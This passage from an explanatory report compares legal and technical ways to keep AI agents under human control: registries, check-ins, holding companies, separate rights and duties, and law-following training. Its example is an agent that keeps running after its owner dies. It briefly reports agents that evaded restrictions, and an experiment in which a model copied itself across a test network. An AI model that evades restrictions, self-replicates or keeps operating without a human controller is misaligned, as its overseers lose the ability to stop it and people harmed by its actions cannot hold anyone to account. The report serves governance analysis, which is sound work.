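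Blycha and colleagues also allow for agents that people cannot easily do without. The owner can narrow an agent's authority instead of ending it, and a contract between two businesses can set notice periods and a fallback if an agent fails. For example, the wholesaler might promise to take orders by telephone. These are among the few provisions in any design that address dependence, but the telephone fallback helps only if café staff still know what to order and the wholesaler still has someone to answer.

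### Weak points in the architecture

The registry requires each agent to have a legal person as its owner, and a company is a legal person. An LLC without human members, of the kind Bayern describes, might therefore qualify as the owner of the agent that controls it. To prevent this, the registry would have to trace each company to a human who can overrule the agent.

The duty to check in has a similar gap. Blycha and colleagues define the clause as requiring the agent to make contact with the control plane, and software can do this every day without anyone's involvement. In one of their examples, an agent must call five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and buys none if nobody answers. That version detects an absent owner much better, provided that a person, not a second agent, gives the answers.

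The control plane would also become a point of failure. Suppose one operator serves 100,000 agents, each of which loses its authority after 24 hours without contact. A 30-hour outage would stop them all, and cafés that relied on them to buy beans would run out. A dishonest operator could also stop a competitor's agents deliberately. Blycha and colleagues want operators to owe duties to a court or regulator, but they have not settled who would regulate the operators or how.

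There is no evidence yet that the system works at scale. Blycha and colleagues describe its protections as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of how attackers might defeat them. Simulations are running on a supercomputer, but results are not yet available. The interlock's effect on speed has not been measured either. Independent tests would be especially useful because the company Nooriam developed and currently maintains the two protocols AULA relies on, and Blycha and colleagues invite governments to confidential commercial discussions.

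### A company under human control

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a structure of two companies instead of a registry of agents. An AI system runs an operating company with a limited purpose, and a holding company controlled by people owns the operating company. The AI system can then make contracts and hold assets through the operating company, while people keep the power to change or close it.

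Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, argues that rules that trace every act to a human stop working when no human played a meaningful part in the decision. He wants to give AI systems a limited legal role without first settling whether they are conscious. He considers this role reversible, as Alexander and Simon consider company status to be.

The holding-company structure relies on existing company law. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's managers or wind the subsidiary up, and the rest of the economy can carry on. The structure also addresses part of the objection to Argentina's bill, which contains none of Kargieman's proposed safeguards for automated companies. The holding company would need technical control of the agent to stop the software as well.

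Brensing also hopes that cooperation will build trust and lead to "expanded agency" for AI systems. If that happened, the operating companies would presumably gain more powers and more customers, and become harder to close. A legislature that wanted to keep the arrangement reversible could set an expiry date for each added power.

### Separate rights and duties

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can take apart. An agent might therefore be sued and own money without having a vote or a right to remain switched on, depending on the problem a society wanted to solve.

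Leibo and colleagues' main model is the arrest of ships. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If no owner appears to pay the claim, a court can have the ship or its cargo seized and sold. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

A short list of rights should be easier to repeal than full personhood, because a legislature can remove one right and leave the duties in place. For example, it could end an agent's power to buy property while still letting people sue it. But courts might add rights to the list, as American courts did for companies.

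People may also object to a repeal because they are attached to a particular system. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that spends decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, until her great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor. They compare this AI to the Whanganui River, whose legal status recognises the local Māori people's duties towards it. Revoking the AI's legal protection might upset the family much as the closure of Doubao's characters upset their users, even if nobody depended on the AI for any practical task.

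### Human control and obedience to law

Hoel and Aguirre want every AI system to be registered and under human control, and they would also require decisions that people can read. A company alone could not provide the human control, so their approach would close the gap that memberless companies leave in AULA. Readable decisions would help the person in control notice trouble, but they may be hard to achieve with large neural networks, and a person with thousands to read each day will probably skim them.

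In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal instructions. The law would treat the agents as "legal actors", which can have duties without being legal persons. If a statute forbade agents to trade after their authority ended, a law-following agent would stop trading even if a careless wholesaler was still willing to sell to it.

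Training agents to stop when their authority is withdrawn would add protection where other businesses do not check credentials, but the training may fail. OpenAI's agents had evaded restrictions before the company's September pause, so it would be unwise to rely on obedience alone to stop an agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on shared systems outside the agents that would link agents to the people responsible for them, collect reports of incidents and undo some of the agents' actions. If the café's agent ordered two tonnes of beans, a marketplace could cancel the order before delivery. The café would also want to withdraw the agent's authority, which is a separate step, because the agent could otherwise place the same order again.

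### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Suppose a programmer builds one that translates food labels for online shops. It earns $800 a month, pays $300 for servers and keeps its savings in a digital wallet that only the agent can open. She dies when the wallet holds $4,000, and her family doesn't know about the agent. Three months later, when the wallet holds $5,500, the agent leaves peanuts off a list of ingredients. A customer falls ill, which costs him or her $20,000 in lost wages and medical bills.

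In most countries the agent and its money would probably pass to the programmer's heirs, or to the state if she had none. The agent is therefore "ownerless" mainly in the sense that nobody knows who owns it. Her heirs cannot switch it off if they don't know it exists, and the customer may not know whom to sue.

Under AULA, the outcome depends on who must answer the check-in. If the programmer had to answer it personally every seven days, the agent would lose its authority within about a week of her death. The shops and the server company would then refuse to deal with it, so it would never write the faulty label. If the agent could check in and renew its credential by itself, it would carry on as before. The customer could still use whatever procedure the law provided to ask the registrar who was responsible, and then claim against the programmer's estate. In either case, her heirs would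 need some way to open the wallet.

With Brensing's two companies, the operating company would survive the programmer's death. Her shares in the holding company would pass to her heirs, who might learn of it from the company register or a letter about unpaid fees. Unless they acted within three months, the agent would write the faulty label. The customer could sue the operating company, but its $5,500 would cover little more than a quarter of the loss. Brensing describes the holding company as a source of ultimate human liability, but its owners would normally have limited liability too, so the customer would need a guarantee or insurance to recover the rest. A second human controller could at least stop the agent as soon as the programmer died.

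If the law had given the agent separate rights and duties, including a duty to answer lawsuits, the customer could sue it by name. A court could order officials to seize the wallet and the software. The great advantage of this design over the others is that it would work even if nobody ever identified the programmer. But unlike a ship held in harbour, a seized agent can have copies running elsewhere. Officials also need the wallet's key to take the money, and software built from free public code might sell for very little.

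Under Hoel and Aguirre's rule, the agent would have no lawful basis for running once its human controller had died. Somebody would still have to notice her death, so the rule would work better if she had to answer check-ins or if the registry of agents were linked to the register of deaths. If the agent's decisions were readable, investigators could more easily find out why the peanuts were missing.

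A surety bond could ensure that the customer receives $20,000, which none of the four designs does. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach would require one at the highest of three levels in his registration scheme, which Blycha and colleagues compare with their own. If the programmer had posted a $20,000 bond, the customer could claim on it even if nobody found the family. When registering the agent, the programmer could also have named a successor, who would then have had the authority to stop it.

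### When each choice has to be made

Some of these choices become difficult sooner than others. An agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts, whereas a shop can start refusing unregistered agents at any time.

| Choice | Best time | Who can make it | Main cost | What happens if some stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register an identified owner | Before the agent's first act | Legislatures, or platforms for their own users | A registrar, and paperwork for each agent | Unregistered agents trade with firms that do not check |
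| Expiring credentials and check-ins | When the agent receives its credentials | Any firm, for its own agents | Interruptions when a renewal fails | Copies of agents run without credentials |
| Refuse agents without valid authority | Before customers rely on them | Any shop, bank or server company | Lost business | The agents go to competitors or other countries |
| Put a human-controlled holding company above the agent's company | When the company forms | Founders, or legislatures for all founders | Fees and accounts for two companies | Founders register elsewhere |
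| Grant rights and duties separately | When the law first gives agents a status | Legislatures | Careful drafting, and lawsuits over its meaning | Another country grants more rights and expects recognition |
| Human control and readable decisions | While developers design the system | Developers and legislatures | Slower work and more staff | Firms elsewhere use faster systems with less oversight |
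| Train agents to obey the law | Before developers release the model | Developers | Training, testing and some mistaken refusals | Users retrain published models to ignore the law |

Reid and colleagues explain why no single organisation can make all these choices. They distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, so it can impose check-ins by itself. In the second, several organisations share a marketplace or platform and must agree on its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority, and an organisation has to rely on public infrastructure it does not control.

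Some agents can be stopped even if not everyone takes part in the scheme. The label-translating agent earns $800 a month and needs $300 of it for servers. If shops that provided more than 62.5% of its income refused to deal with it, it would earn less than it spent. If those shops provided 90%, it would earn $80 and lose $220 a month, and its $4,000 would last about 18 months. A server company could stop it much sooner by refusing its payments, unless it found another supplier in a country outside the scheme.

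Refusing to trade with an agent doesn't help if the agent can steal what it needs. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made each computer trivially easy to break into, so this is weak evidence about what would happen on a well-defended network. It does show the limit of a registry, because a copy running on stolen computers has no server bill to pay, and somebody who downloads published weights can start one without asking a registrar.

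Waiting to require registration also leaves more agents without records. Suppose owners fail to register one agent in ten. A requirement that begins when there are a million agents would leave 100,000 unregistered, while one that begins when there are ten million would leave a million, and any shop that refused all unregistered agents would lose far more business. A government that starts late can reduce the disruption by registering agents in stages, beginning with those that can move money.

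### What laws and standards had adopted by December 2026

No country has adopted a complete system of this kind. The European Union has come closest to compulsory registration. Its AI Act requires providers of listed high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in a public database before putting the systems on the market, although these duties are not yet in force. Blycha and colleagues think that most agents probably fall outside the list. The database also records only that a system exists and who provides it, so a wholesaler could not use it to check whether the café's agent still had authority to buy beans.

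Many governments already run digital identity systems for people and companies, and some of these could be extended to agents. The EU's framework allows for a digital wallet that holds proof that a person is authorised to act for somebody else. But according to Blycha and colleagues, no such framework in force covers AI agents. A draft law presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner. The American standards agency NIST has started work on identity and authorisation for agents.

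Expiring credentials have spread faster, because a company can use them without waiting for legislation. Idira, which the security firm Palo Alto Networks launched in May 2026, gives an agent credentials for a single task and cancels them when the task ends. Microsoft's identity system for agents requires each agent to have a human sponsor. NVIDIA's software for confining agents issues new credentials whenever it restarts an agent's protected environment, and the old ones stop working.

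These products enforce the policy of the company that uses them. Another company can use them to identify an agent and see what it can technically access, but not to find out how much the owner has authorised it to spend. The main open protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other do not provide that information either. AULA's protocol for proving an agent's legal authority is meant to provide it, but still lacks a detailed technical specification.

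Wyoming company law requires human control of the state's registered DAOs, while Delaware's rules for AI-run companies are still a draft. Brensing's two-tier structure is at an earlier stage, and a pilot using EU limited companies is being developed. No legislature is known to have given an AI agent even a short list of its own rights and duties, and no country appears to require developers to train agents to refuse illegal instructions.

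Blycha and colleagues report that banks have already begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer has authorised. This also shuts out agents whose owners have given them clear and valid authority.
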